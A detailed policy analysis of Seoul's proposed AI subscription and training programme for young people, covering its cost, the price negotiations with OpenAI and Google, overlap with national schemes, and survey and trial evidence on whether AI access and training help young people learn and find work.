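In the November interview, Park said the city should check whether the AI subscription programme overlaps with similar AI support from the national government. Nobody seems to have published an answer. When Park spoke to 이투데이 on 1 December about trimming duplicate schemes, the example was the transport card.

The answer may differ between the subscriptions and the training. Jun (2026), in *AI, new growth engines, youth welfare, regions to receive big boost*, outlined the national government's spending plans for 2027 as they stood in August. The AI money in that outline was for semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI". For young people, the government planned university internship semesters that count towards a degree, and a fund that would pay up to 1.2 million won a year for each child up to the age of 18. The outline includes no AI subscriptions,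 but it is a short summary of a budget of more than 800 trillion won and could easily have left out a smaller scheme.

President Lee Jae-myung campaigned in 2025 on "AI for everyone" (모두의 AI), a promise to give all citizens free use of an advanced AI service. If people in Seoul can get a national service that is good enough for studying and looking for work, the case for a city subscription becomes much weaker. The council should therefore ask how far the government has got with the plan and how good the service is.

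The training is more likely to overlap with national programmes. The labour ministry has for several years paid for intensive digital courses, including AI courses, through K-Digital Training. Those courses suit people who can study for months, while the city's training would be open to anyone with a subscription, so some people might well use both. The government's youth policy plan for 2026 to 2030, *제2차 청년정책 기본계획* (2025), has one chapter on jobs and another on education and vocational training. The planned internship semesters seem closer to the city's internships for university students than to the AI subscription programme.

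Prior consultation is partly meant to find duplicate programmes, so the ministry's reply might also settle whether this one is a duplicate. It would be odd for the council to cut the programme on that ground before the ministry replies, as it was for the city to ask for the money before then.

### The review since November

As of 5 December, there seem to be no news reports on whether the standing committees or the budget committee have approved, reduced or removed the 26.6 billion won.

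Before the review began, both sides seemed open to compromise. Oh said on 29 October that he would try to get the proposal through unchanged but would accept well-founded criticism, 김 reported. A city official told 김 that the council would now find it awkward to oppose the programme unconditionally. Park said in November that the council could actively discuss a properly prepared programme so that more young people would benefit.

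Park has also said that this budget should put the needs of vulnerable people first. That priority and the doubts about the 500,000 places suggest a smaller programme that starts with disadvantaged applicants. The council could do this without Oh's consent, because it only has to reduce the budget item. At the same cost per person, 100,000 places would need about 5.3 billion won, slightly less than the amount the council refused in September. But the cost per person might rise, because a smaller order would give the city less bargaining power.

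## What the subscriptions would cost

The city set aside 26.6 billion won for the programme without a firm price for the subscriptions. Oh says that before the council cut the money in September, OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply ChatGPT and Gemini for $2.50 per user, and that they now refuse to sell at that price. How many people the city can serve and how much training it can afford will depend largely on the price they accept instead.

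### The offer and its withdrawal

On 2 July Oh told reporters that OpenAI was supplying California State University with ChatGPT for about $2.20 per student per month, and that Seoul was negotiating a lower price, 정 reported. The price he later announced was slightly higher than the university's. On 27 October he said the companies had offered much lower prices than the city had imagined, and he thought they valued Seoul highly as a symbol, according to 김. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless Seoul was going to get a better service than the university.

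By 15 October Oh was saying that the discount had fallen through and that the cut had made talks about 2027 and later years harder, 정 reported. Two weeks later he said the companies no longer trusted the city because they had expected a contract, did not get one, and saw their trade secrets exposed. He called it a heavy burden to budget for the programme again with no guarantee of a deal. 김 pointed out that even if the council approves the money, the programme's start date and form will depend on the talks with the companies.

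Neither 김 nor Park quotes OpenAI or Google, so this account comes only from Oh. A broken agreement plausibly annoyed the companies, but the city shares the blame. Oh said he agreed to the price because he was sure the money would come, although the council's Democratic majority could refuse it.

The complaint about trade secrets also makes sense. If other cities and universities learn that Seoul pays $2.50, they will ask for the same price. But Oh himself gave the figure at two public events in October.

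Their refusal might partly be a negotiating position. They know how much money the city has asked for, how many people it wants to cover, and how much the mayor wants the programme. The city would have had more bargaining power if it had kept any of this private, though a public budget makes that difficult.

### A monthly price

The $2.50 is almost certainly a monthly rate. Park wrote that local reports described it that way, though in the remarks 김 quoted, Oh gave it only as a price per person. If $2.50 covered a whole year, 500,000 subscriptions would cost less than 1.7 billion won, about a sixteenth of the 2027 allocation. Oh had also compared Seoul's price with a monthly price.

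The September budget also supports this reading. The city requested 11,250 won per person, which is exactly three months at 3,750 won, or $2.50 a month at 1,500 won to the dollar. The Korea Times' *Seoul Learn offers students free access to ChatGPT, other premium AI tools* (2026) used the same exchange rate in June, when it converted $14 to 21,000 won. Three months also remained in the budget year after the council's vote on 11 September.

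This is an inference, and the city's own breakdown of the September sum could confirm or refute it. It is weakened by the fact that the money was for a pilot that included practical training as well as subscriptions, according to 정 (2026), in *[ET톡] AI 사다리를 걷어차서는 안 되는 이유*, and three months of subscriptions would have used up all of it. The city may have planned to pay for the training from another budget or to start it in 2027. Still, the match is so close that it seems unlikely to be chance.

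The exchange rate also affects the new budget. Park's conversion of the city's total implies a rate of about 1,333 won to the dollar. At that rate, the 3,750 won a month that the city apparently expected to pay for each subscription is worth $2.81. The companies could therefore raise their dollar price by about an eighth without the city paying more won than it planned in August.

### Which subscription

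The cheapest paid version of ChatGPT in Korea is Go, at 13,000 won a month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT Advertising Service' in Korea for Free and Go Plans* (2026). ChatGPT Plus and Pro cost more. Google sells AI Plus for 11,000 won and AI Pro for 29,000 won, according to 최's *오픈AI '청소년' vs 구글 '대학생'⋯AI 격전지 된 교실* (2026).

The cheap plans mostly let people do more of what the free tier already offers. The Asia Business Daily reported in January that Go has higher limits on messages, file uploads and image generation. At that time, Google AI Plus came with 200 credits a month for tasks such as making videos, compared with 100 on the free plan and 1,000 on AI Pro. The city calls the service "high-performance", a description that would fit AI Pro much better than AI Plus.

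It is unclear from Oh's price which plan he had in mind. At Park's exchange rate, $2.50 is about 74% below the list price of Go and 89% below that of AI Pro. The smaller discount seems more likely, which would suggest a cheap plan like Go. However, by Oh's account, California State University pays even less than $2.50 for ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities.

The choice of plan also affects whether participants see ads. Since 19 June, OpenAI has shown ads to adults in Korea who use the free plan or Go, but not to those on Plus, Pro or Edu. If the city bought ordinary Go subscriptions, OpenAI could earn money from both the city and advertisers. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI brings ChatGPT ads to Korea, keeps paid plans ad-free* (2026), the ads are labelled "sponsored", do not appear in conversations about sensitive topics such as mental health and politics, and give advertisers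 only overall figures on views and clicks. A city that buys half a million subscriptions could reasonably ask for a version without ads.

### What 26.6 billion won would buy

The 2027 proposal budgets 53,200 won per person, or 4,433 won (about $3.33) a month, which has to cover training as well as the subscription. The table shows what would happen at different prices, using 1,333 won to the dollar.

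| Monthly price per person | Cost of 500,000 subscriptions for a year (won) | Left for training, or shortfall (won) | People covered if all the money went on subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50, the price Oh announced | 20.0 billion | 6.6 billion left | All 500,000 |
| $3.33 | 26.6 billion | Nothing left | All 500,000 |
| $5 | 40.0 billion | 13.4 billion short | 333,000 |
| 11,000 won, list price of Google AI Plus | 66.0 billion | 39.4 billion short | 202,000 |
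| 13,000 won, list price of ChatGPT Go | 78.0 billion | 51.4 billion short | 171,000 |
| 29,000 won, list price of Google AI Pro | 174.0 billion | 147.4 billion short | 76,000 |

Even at the old price, little money is left for training. The remaining 6.6 billion won comes to 13,200 won per person, about $10 for the year. That might pay for online lessons and automatic feedback, but it would not buy half a million people much time with a teacher. If only one participant in ten took a proper course, the city could spend 132,000 won on each.

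A fairly small price rise would use up much of this money. At $3 a month, only 2.6 billion won would remain for training. If the won fell back to 1,500 to the dollar, the old price would leave 4.1 billion, and any price above $2.96 would leave nothing. If the companies charge more and the budget stays the same, the city may have to cut the training. This matters for the vote because the Democrats, who hold the council majority, like that part of the programme best. Their September forum, led by the councillor Ham Dae-geon, agreed that AI support for young people should go beyond paying their subscription fees, 정 reported.

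The 2027 money might not have to cover twelve full months, though. If the programme started in April and the city paid monthly, nine months would fall in 2027 and three in 2028. At $2.50 a month, the subscriptions would cost 15 billion won in the first year and 5 billion in the second. The city could then afford up to $4.43 a month in 2027 if it spent nothing on training, but the council would have to approve the money for the last three months a year later.

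The city could also save money by paying only for accounts that people use, since some participants will sign up and then forget about the service. If a third of them never logged in, paying only for active accounts would save about 6.7 billion won at the old price, roughly as much as the whole training budget. The companies might ask for a higher price per account in return.

### Whether the price had a precedent

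According to 김, Oh said on 29 October that the $2.50 price had no precedent anywhere in the world. But Oh himself had cited a lower price, $2.20, in July.

The companies have also given subscriptions away. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go to people in India who signed up during a promotion. A few days earlier, Google and the Indian telecoms company Jio began offering 18 months of Google AI Pro at no extra charge to customers on eligible mobile plans, starting with those aged 18 to 25. That age group overlaps heavily with the one in Seoul's proposal, and Google AI Pro is the more expensive of the two plans that Google sells to Korean students.

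Recent offers in Korea are an even closer comparison. On 23 August, while the council was considering the supplementary budget, Google began offering university and graduate students in Korea a free year of AI Plus, or AI Pro for 7,300 won a month, about a quarter of the list price, for up to four years, 최 reported. In February, SKKU's *chatGPT info* (2026), a notice page at Sungkyunkwan University, described a promotion by OpenAI and the Korean internet company Kakao that sold ChatGPT Pro, normally $200 a month, for 29,000 won, a discount of about 90%.

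Oh's claim was about the price, and $2.50 is not especially low for a basic plan, though it would be remarkable for a top plan. He could fairly answer that these offers were promotions, which a company can limit or end when it likes, or deals with a university. A contract between a city and an AI company to cover half a million ordinary residents may well be new.

This weakens his case against the council, because the city may not have lost a one-time bargain in September. It also means that if the city buys Google AI Plus, it would be paying for something that many university students can get from Google for free. If 200,000 of the 500,000 places went to students who could use Google's offer, the city would spend about 8 billion won on them at $2.50 a month. It could avoid this by buying a better plan for students, or by directing them to the free offer and keeping its own places for young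 people who are not at university. The second option would fit Oh's argument about fairness better, as long as Google keeps the offer open.

### Why a company would sell so cheaply

OpenAI could earn more by selling subscriptions to the city at a large discount than by selling them to individuals at the list price. If the city bought ChatGPT Go for 500,000 people at $2.50 a month, OpenAI would receive about 1.67 billion won a month. To collect the same amount at the list price, it would need about 128,000 of those people, or 26%, to subscribe. If fewer than that would have bought Go themselves, OpenAI would earn more from the city's deal.

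This leaves out the cost of running the service, which rises as people use it more. A company that expects most participants to ask a few questions a week can offer a much lower price than one that expects them to generate videos all day. A company may also spend less on advertising and collecting payments, since the city would find the users and pay one large bill.

The companies also want young people to get used to their products. According to 최, OpenAI's new service for teenagers and Google's offer to university students share a strategy of making AI part of students' daily work. A 20-year-old who learns to write and study with Gemini may keep using it for years and later prefer it at work. The first year's revenue is not very important to a company with that aim.

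OpenAI has wider interests in Korea too. Its *AI in South Korea* (2025) praised the country's chip manufacturing, digital infrastructure and educated workforce, and set out policies for spreading the use of AI there. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met President Lee in San Francisco. Han (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that the company was expanding its partnerships with the Korean government and large companies, including large-scale adoption of ChatGPT. A contract with Seoul would be good publicity for this effort, which fits Oh's remark about the city's value as a symbol.

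The companies still have these motives after the September cut, so the city has some reason to hope for another low price. But the companies may need Seoul less than they did in the summer. Google can now reach many of the same young people through its own student offer, without waiting for a council vote.

### When the year ends

After twelve months, participants would have to pay for the service themselves, return to the free tier or hope the city renewed the programme. Keeping ChatGPT Go would cost them 156,000 won a year at the current list price. Many could probably afford that, especially if they had found a job in the meantime. But the disadvantaged participants Oh most wants to help would be the most likely to lose access, which would reopen the gap he describes.

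If one participant in ten then paid for Go, OpenAI would collect 7.8 billion won over the following year. That would not be improper, and people who chose to pay would presumably find the service worth the money. But the city's spending would also help OpenAI win customers, which is valuable to the company, so the city should ask for something in return.

Renewing the programme for everyone at $2.50 per person per month would cost about 20 billion won a year, excluding training. The city would have less bargaining power at renewal, because half a million residents would be used to the service and would notice if it stopped. It could protect itself by agreeing on a second-year price now, while the companies still want the contract.

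Dependence on one supplier is less of a worry than with most software, because people can switch chatbots in minutes and much of what they learn about using one probably carries over to the next. Stored files are harder to move. Google AI Plus includes 400 gigabytes of storage, and a participant who had filled it would have to pay, move the files or delete them. The contract could require the companies to help people export their files and past conversations. It could also bar the companies from asking for card details at the start, so that nobody ended up paying because they forgot to cancel.

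Participants in Seoul Learn AI, the city's small scheme for 서울런 members, can spend their monthly credits on any of the scheme's services, so they are not tied to one company. But The Asia Business Daily reported a figure of 20,000 won a month per person, about six times the price Oh had negotiated. At 20,000 won a month, 26.6 billion won would cover about 111,000 people for a year.

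## Whether cost keeps young people from using AI

Oh's case for the AI subscription programme assumes that many young people want a paid AI service but go without because of the price. That is plausible, since even 13,000 won a month matters to someone without a job. But most Korean surveys measure how many people use AI, pay for it or would like it free, and none of these figures shows how many don't subscribe because of the price.

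### The city's survey

The city's August survey received 6,466 responses, 6,114 of them from people aged 19 to 39. Asked whether they wanted to take part, 3,295 people in that age group answered "very much so" and 2,005 answered "yes", 정 reported. Together they make up the 86.7% that the city publicised. Another 3.1% said no, and the rest were neutral.

Respondents could also choose the kinds of help they needed most, and 71.8% of all 6,466 chose a subscription, 51.3% training in how to use AI, 35.8% an official AI qualification, and about 35% packs of ready-made prompts. More than a quarter did not choose a subscription, even though it would be free.

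The survey's 86.7% is probably too high for young people in general. The city does not seem to have published how it found the respondents, but 352 of them were outside the 19 to 39 age range, which suggests an open form that anyone could fill in. People who hope for a free subscription have more reason to fill in such a form than people who don't care about AI. A random sample of 6,114 people would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct for this kind of bias.

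There also seems to be no separate published figure for people aged 19 to 29, the only ones eligible for the programme. People in their thirties are more likely to have jobs, which could make them more interested in AI or more able to pay for it themselves, so it is hard to guess which way their answers moved the result.

A more serious problem is that people may want a free subscription even if its price was not a barrier. A student who already pays for Google AI Pro might say yes to save money, and someone happy with the free tier might say yes out of curiosity about the paid one. A job seeker who wanted to subscribe but could not afford it would also say yes. The survey counts all three answers the same way, but only the job seeker's supports Oh's argument.

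To find out whether cost keeps young people from using AI, the city would need to know what each person uses now, what they pay, what their household earns and how much they would be willing to pay. It does not seem to have published these figures. It could ask for this information on the programme's application form at almost no cost.

Some participants at the City Hall event on 27 October complained about fees. According to 김, young people there described using AI to enter contests outside their own fields and to develop business ideas, from market research to content. Keen users like these may well find the fees a burden, but they differ from young people who find the free tier good enough.

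### Who pays now

Oh's most direct evidence is his July claim, which 백 reported, that six in ten university students give up on the latest AI because of the cost. The source of this figure is unclear. It is close to the 58% of Korean adults who do not pay for AI, whatever their reason, in an October online survey of 802 people. If Oh's figure includes students who do not want a subscription as well as those who cannot afford one, it overstates the problem.

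About 36% of respondents to the October survey would pay nothing, according to *소비자 64% "생성형 AI, 답변 부정확"⋯결제는 '月 2만원 미만' 최다* (안 and 최, 2026). Since 58% pay nothing now, at least 22% do not pay but would be willing to. They are the closest match in the data to people kept out by price, though some may simply not have got round to subscribing. Some of the 36% may also be too poor to consider paying, so the share kept out by price could be higher than 22%.

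The largest group, 38%, would pay for AI, but less than 20,000 won a month. The cheapest plans from OpenAI and Google cost less than that, so price may be less of an obstacle than Oh suggests, at least for a basic plan. When asked what bothered them about AI, 51% of respondents chose cost, behind inaccurate answers (64%) and security and privacy (53%), while 30% found the services complicated to use.

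A survey by the marketing company Incross found that about one adult in four pays for generative AI, compared with 42% in the survey 안 and 최 reported. The gap is a good reason not to rely on either number. Those who pay spend an average of 36,000 won a month, and people in their forties spend the most, according to 이데일리's *생성형 AI 유료 구독, 월평균 3만6000원 쓴다”…40대 지출 '최대'* (2026). This fits Oh's view, because people in their forties usually earn more than people in their twenties, but AI may also save them more time at work.

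Whether people pay for AI is a poor indicator of how much they need it. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) describes Kirby Plessas, an American AI enthusiast with two subscriptions, who outside work uses chatbots to plan family parties and adjust cocktail recipes.

Official surveys cover use more than payment. The Bank of Korea surveyed about 5,500 workers in 2025 and found that roughly two-thirds of those aged 18 to 29 used generative AI at work, compared with about a third of those aged 50 to 64. Workers with postgraduate degrees were almost twice as likely to use it as the least educated. This suggests that the city should worry more about young people who did not go to university than about students. But education also affects people's jobs, and a warehouse worker may have little use for a chatbot at work even if it is free.

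In *AI 사다리를 걷어차서는 안 되는 이유*, a column supporting the programme, 정 (2026) wrote that the share of young people who had tried generative AI rose from 18% in 2023 to 45% in 2025. The 2023 figure may cover people of all ages, because it is close to the 17.6% that the Ministry of Science and ICT found for the whole population that year. If so, the share among young people would be considerably higher.

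The National Information Society Agency, a government body, measures digital inequality every year with an index that covers access to devices and the internet, digital skills, and use. In 2024, low-income people scored about 96% of the national average, while older people scored about 71%. Low income does not seem to keep many Koreans offline, although the index was not designed to measure who can afford a paid chatbot.

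Oh's argument depends most on how payment for AI varies with family income among Koreans in their twenties, but there seems to be no published survey of this.

The best evidence that money affects access concerns universities. 안 (2026) reports in *내년 3월부터 대학생 생성형 AI 공동구독…미래대응기금 200억 투입* that the education ministry surveyed 203 universities in November and found that 146 already pay for AI subscriptions, at about 133 million won each. National and public universities provided the most support, followed by private four-year universities and then junior colleges. Universities in and around Seoul provided more than those elsewhere. A student's access to a paid service therefore depends partly on where they study. But students in Seoul are better off than most, and many may already have the subscriptions the city wants to buy.

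### What a free account lacks

People who do not pay can still use the main chatbots, but they get less access to the strongest models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, free users could send it ten messages every five hours before being switched to a smaller model, while ChatGPT Plus subscribers could send 160 every three hours. Free users could choose the slower reasoning mode, which is better at hard problems, only about once a day. OpenAI has since released several newer models and often changes its limits, but free tiers generally work this way.

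The cheapest paid plans, such as ChatGPT Go and Google AI Plus, offer a smaller improvement over the free tier.

How much these limits matter depends on the work. Ten messages are enough to improve a cover letter or prepare for an interview, but not to spend an afternoon building an app. Someone who runs out can switch to another company's free chatbot, though this becomes tedious if the work involves many files. The gap between free and paid plans is probably widest for AI agents, which can work on a task for hours and use far more computing power than a chat, so companies mostly reserve heavy use of them for paying customers. Entrants in the city's contest for AI agents may need more than a free or cheap paid plan.

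Seoul Learn AI, the city's existing scheme for 서울런 members, gives a rough idea of how far a modest allowance goes. Each participant gets 10,000 credits a month. According to The Asia Business Daily, an ordinary exchange uses 1 to 10 credits, one with an attached file uses 40 to 50, and an image uses 100 to 300. The credits would cover at least 33 ordinary exchanges a day, which is plenty for most people. But someone who works mainly with long documents would get only about seven or eight, and someone who makes images might get only one.

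### Access, quality and skill

Young people may have no AI service, lack a strong one, or not know how to use the one they have. Oh tends to treat these as one gap in speeches, but they need different remedies.

Few young people in Seoul are likely to have no access to AI, since anyone with a phone can use a free chatbot. More than 80% of the adults in the Incross survey had used AI. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 95% of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates used it.

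The national government also plans to guarantee basic access. Under its "AI for Everyone" initiative, it intended to launch a free general-purpose chatbot in 2026 that runs mainly on Korean models, and to offer personal assistants for tasks such as learning and managing money from 2027 (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). Companies that join would get government-funded computing power. They would have to keep essential functions free even after that support ended, but could charge for premium features. The fee is therefore unlikely to be holding back someone who still uses no AI. A subscription alone would do little for young people who have withdrawn from social life, though the coordinators and visiting trainers in the city's plan might reach some of them.

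Paid AI services are better than free ones, but it is uncertain how many people are limited by this difference. At least a fifth of adults pay nothing now but would pay something, and universities differ in what they can provide. A subscription would remove the difference for young people, but only for a year and only if the city bought a service much stronger than the free one. The national initiative would leave much of the difference in place, because companies could still charge for their best features.

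The evidence is better that people want help using AI. Half the respondents to the city's survey chose training. 신 and 양 (2026) reported in *청년 53.8% "근로단축·고용 유지 기대"… 86.4% "교육 희망"* that 86.4% of young people want training to deal with the job insecurity that AI brings. In Britain, Stephenson and Armstrong found that nearly all students already used AI, but many thought their universities were too slow to offer guidance, tools and organised support.

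People may want a course in a skill they already have, or a subscription they can already afford. Seoul Learn AI's regular test could measure skills more directly. It has 13 questions on using, understanding and critically judging AI and five on ethics. The city could give it to a random group of young people from different backgrounds. If those from poorer families scored much lower, Oh would have better support for his claim of an "AI caste system" than he has now.

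A subscription lets people practise, but it does not teach them how to check an answer or when to distrust one. At the price Oh announced, three-quarters of the programme's money would pay for subscriptions and one-quarter for training. The surveys do not show that price is the main obstacle, so they do not support that split.

### Universal or income-based eligibility

Oh's promise to help young people regardless of their means has a parallel in national policy. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, distinguished the "AI for Everyone" initiative from cash welfare: "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce." On this view, AI is more like a library than a welfare benefit, and it would be strange to require proof of poverty to use it.

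This argument suits the national chatbot better than the city's programme, because the chatbot would be open to everyone, while the programme has too few places for everyone who is eligible. Even with priority for disadvantaged applicants, a poor applicant who just misses the definition of disadvantaged could lose a place to a rich one. Accepting people in the order they apply, as the city did for Seoul Learn AI, would make this worse because it favours those who hear about the offer early.

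Giving places to people who already pay for AI would also be expensive. If participants are as likely to pay for AI as the adults in the Incross survey and the survey 안 and 최 reported, 125,000 to 210,000 of the 500,000 already have a paid service. At 53,200 won each, their places would cost the city 6.7 billion to 11.2 billion won.

An income test would direct more of the money to people who need it, but it is hard to design for this age group. Many students earn almost nothing even if their parents are wealthy. Testing parents' income would solve that problem but exclude young people whose parents can afford to help but don't. A strict limit would also exclude people whose households earn slightly too much, and some who qualify would never apply because the forms are tiresome or they don't want others to know they are poor.

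The city could avoid some of this by using existing records. It already has lists of welfare recipients and 서울런 members, and the national student aid system sorts applicants by household income. People on these lists could qualify automatically. This would be cheaper than a new means test, but it would miss low-paid workers who receive no benefits and are not students.

A new national scheme gives the city another way to choose recipients. On 6 December the education ministry announced that university students would get free access to paid AI services from March 2027. The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026) reports that the ministry will contribute about 20 billion won in the first year and universities will pay part of the cost, with larger subsidies for those with few resources, such as small private universities outside the capital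 region. The scheme covers undergraduates and graduate students, and 167 universities want to join. If both schemes go ahead as planned, many students in Seoul could get two free subscriptions in the same year, which partly answers Park Yu-jin's question about overlap.

However, at the $2.50 a month Oh had hoped for, the 20 billion won in national money would pay for only about 500,000 of Korea's more than two million students for a year. The 20 billion won is also only slightly more than the universities in the ministry's survey already spend together. The universities' own contributions will cover more students, and as a group they may negotiate a lower price, but they will have to pay for any use beyond the amount in the original contract. They may therefore limit how much each student can use.

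Even so, the scheme, like Google's student offer, is a reason to reserve city subscriptions for young people outside university. Job seekers, workers without degrees and people leaving care have no university to buy a subscription for them, and they include many of the people Oh named in his campaign. The city could offer them subscriptions first and accept students only if their university provides nothing comparable. Enrolment is much easier to check than income. The rule would give subscriptions to some well-off graduates and make some poor students wait, but those students would have another way to get a paid service.

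## Whether AI access and training help young people learn and find work

Even if the subscriptions reached the right people, they would achieve little unless they helped those people learn something useful or find work. Researchers have run many randomized trials of AI's effect on learning, but they have studied its effect on jobs far less.

Most of these trials compare people who use a chatbot with people who don't, which greatly limits how well their results apply to Seoul. The city's programme would add only the difference between a free and a paid service, plus any effect of the training. No published trial seems to have measured the benefit of upgrading from free to paid. Several of the existing trials also used weaker models than free users now get.

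### Practice scores and unaided tests

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes the best-known of these trials, which took place in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. It covered four 90-minute maths sessions, according to the news site PsyPost. One group practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another with a version that gave hints but held back the answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group, and those with the hint-giving version did 127% better.

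Then all the pupils took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group. Those who had used the hints had more than doubled their practice scores, but KQED reported that they scored about the same as the textbook group on the exam. A practice score measures what the pupil and the chatbot can do together, so it is a poor measure of what the pupil can do alone.

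Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found something similar in adults using a newer model. In their second experiment, 585 Americans worked on fractions for about 15 minutes. Some had a GPT-5 assistant, which the researchers took away before the last three problems. They solved 71% of those problems, compared with 77% for people who never had the assistant. The first experiment showed a larger gap, but its rules for excluding weak participants probably removed more of them from the group without AI.

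About 61% of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Since participants chose how to use the assistant, some of this difference may come from existing differences between the two groups. Participants were also paid the same whether or not they solved the problems, so someone studying for a job might try harder.

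*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (October 2026) covers a longer period in a course on mathematical proof. It compared 75 students who got early access to an AI support system with 78 who had to wait. Early access raised homework scores by about 2.6 points. On a midterm without AI, the early group scored about 2.5 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

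Contractor and Reyes (2026) found more encouraging results in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some could use ChatGPT. On a test straight afterwards, which everyone was supposed to take without AI, the ChatGPT group got 63.5% of the questions right and the other group 56.3%. A week later the ChatGPT group was still ahead by 3.9 percentage points, though the evidence for this smaller gain is weaker.

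Some students broke the rules on the first test, and more of them came from the group with AI. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain by almost half. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so the smaller gain on that test is easier to trust.

Both groups in this trial studied for the same amount of time. Students with ChatGPT wrote less and used the time this saved to read and search. Outside a laboratory, they might have stopped early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of records from a commercial learning platform and found that students in the ChatGPT era spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them. The study was not an experiment, so other changes may have contributed, but it shows why a gain measured in a fixed half-hour may not carry over to ordinary life.

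Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found that scores rose by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a group of 100 past seven or eight classmates. That would be a good result for a cheap programme. But many of the experiments tested specially designed tutors, while Seoul would mostly be buying general-purpose chatbots.

Course grades are a poor measure of whether AI helps students learn. The Daily Hampshire Gazette (2025) reported that using AI did little for students' grades in a semester-long experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Even a large rise would have been hard to interpret, because students can use AI to do graded work for them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) examined more than 500,000 grades at a large research university and found that the share of A grades rose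 by 13 percentage points in courses with more writing and coding, which AI can do. The rise was larger where homework counted for more, which suggests that AI was doing some of the homework.

### What teaching adds

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from a World Bank trial in Nigeria with teachers present. The researchers held a lottery among pupils, mostly aged about 15, who had asked to join an after-school English programme at nine public schools. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers gave them prompts that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, and walked around to keep them on task.

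On a pencil-and-paper test afterwards, the winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English and 0.31 higher in knowledge of AI. They also did better on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year, so it is less likely that they had learned only how to pass the researchers' test.

However, the pupils who lost the lottery got no extra sessions. Eighteen hours of supervised English would probably have helped the winners even without a chatbot, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the sessions from that of the chatbot. In addition, 36% of the winners and half of the losers missed the final test. If the absent pupils differed between the two groups, the real gain could be larger or smaller than measured.

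*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports a trial in Chile that comes closer to separating the effect of access from that of teaching. Gallegos built a chatbot from the materials of a university econometrics course, and students could open it with a free ChatGPT account. Before the midterm exam, a random third of 303 students got three emails encouraging them to use it. The emails raised the share who used the chatbot by 11 percentage points but barely changed exam results.

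Before the final exam, about half of the students got three emails advising them to ask the chatbot for step-by-step reasoning, generate practice questions and check the answers. These students scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, and their chance of passing rose by about 13 percentage points from 65%. The emails also raised the share of students using the chatbot by 11 percentage points. The first set of emails had done the same without improving results, so the advice on how to use the chatbot probably explains the better results. However, students may also have been readier to follow advice because the final exam mattered more to them than the midterm.

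This supports the training in Seoul's programme but does little to justify paying for subscriptions. The Chilean students improved with a free service and three emails. At Oh's old price, 13,200 won per person would be left for training, and even that could pay for something similar. But the emails were about one exam in one course. General advice to half a million people, with goals as different as opening a shop and passing a civil service exam, might do much less.

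OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes another trial that separated the effects of access and teaching, run by researchers at Bocconi University in Italy with more than 1,000 students. ChatGPT made students' work better and more coherent, while an exercise in causal reasoning helped them think of a wider range of ideas. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and took part in the research. Also, work done with ChatGPT does not show what students learned. Still, the result fits the Chilean one, because teaching added something the chatbot did not.

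### Who gains most

Oh wants the programme to narrow a gap caused by wealth, which will happen only if poorer participants gain more from it than better-off ones.

The strongest evidence for the plan comes from Argentina. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With an AI assistant, the gap shrank by about three-quarters, to 0.14. When everyone then answered questions without AI, the less educated participants kept a small part of their gain, but a sizable gap reappeared.

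People in Seoul may already get much of this benefit from free chatbots. The assistant in the trial ran on GPT-4.1, and ChatGPT's free users have had access to a newer model since August 2025. If a free chatbot is enough to write a good answer to the boss, a paid one will not close the gap much further. The less educated participants also used the assistant less skilfully, for example by writing less detailed prompts, so stronger tools might do more for people who already know how to use them.

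Other trials have also found larger gains among people who already had an advantage. In Nigeria, all groups gained, but pupils from better-off families and those with better earlier grades gained more. De Simone and colleagues had heard that some poorer pupils were using a computer for almost the first time, which is much less likely in Seoul. Cruces and colleagues also cite a trial by Otis and colleagues that offered AI business advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya. The advice did not measurably raise revenue or profit on average, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost.

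The Kenyan result casts some doubt on Oh's hope that subscribers will start successful companies. A chatbot can suggest many ways to improve a shop, but the owner has to recognize the bad suggestions. The city's mentors and trainers might help with that if there were enough of them.

In some skilled work, the benefit of AI also depends on experience. Autor and colleagues (2026), whose trial Contractor and Reyes summarise, found that using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. By contrast, in a study of 5,172 customer-support agents that Cruces and colleagues cite, novices and less skilled agents gained most, solving about a third more problems per hour. This may be because a customer-support tool can pass on good agents' answers, while a lawyer has to judge whether a draft is right.

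The gap could still narrow in Seoul. But giving everyone the same subscription could easily help the best-prepared participants most, which is a good reason to give disadvantaged participants more training than the rest, as the city plans to do through its coordinators and visiting trainers.

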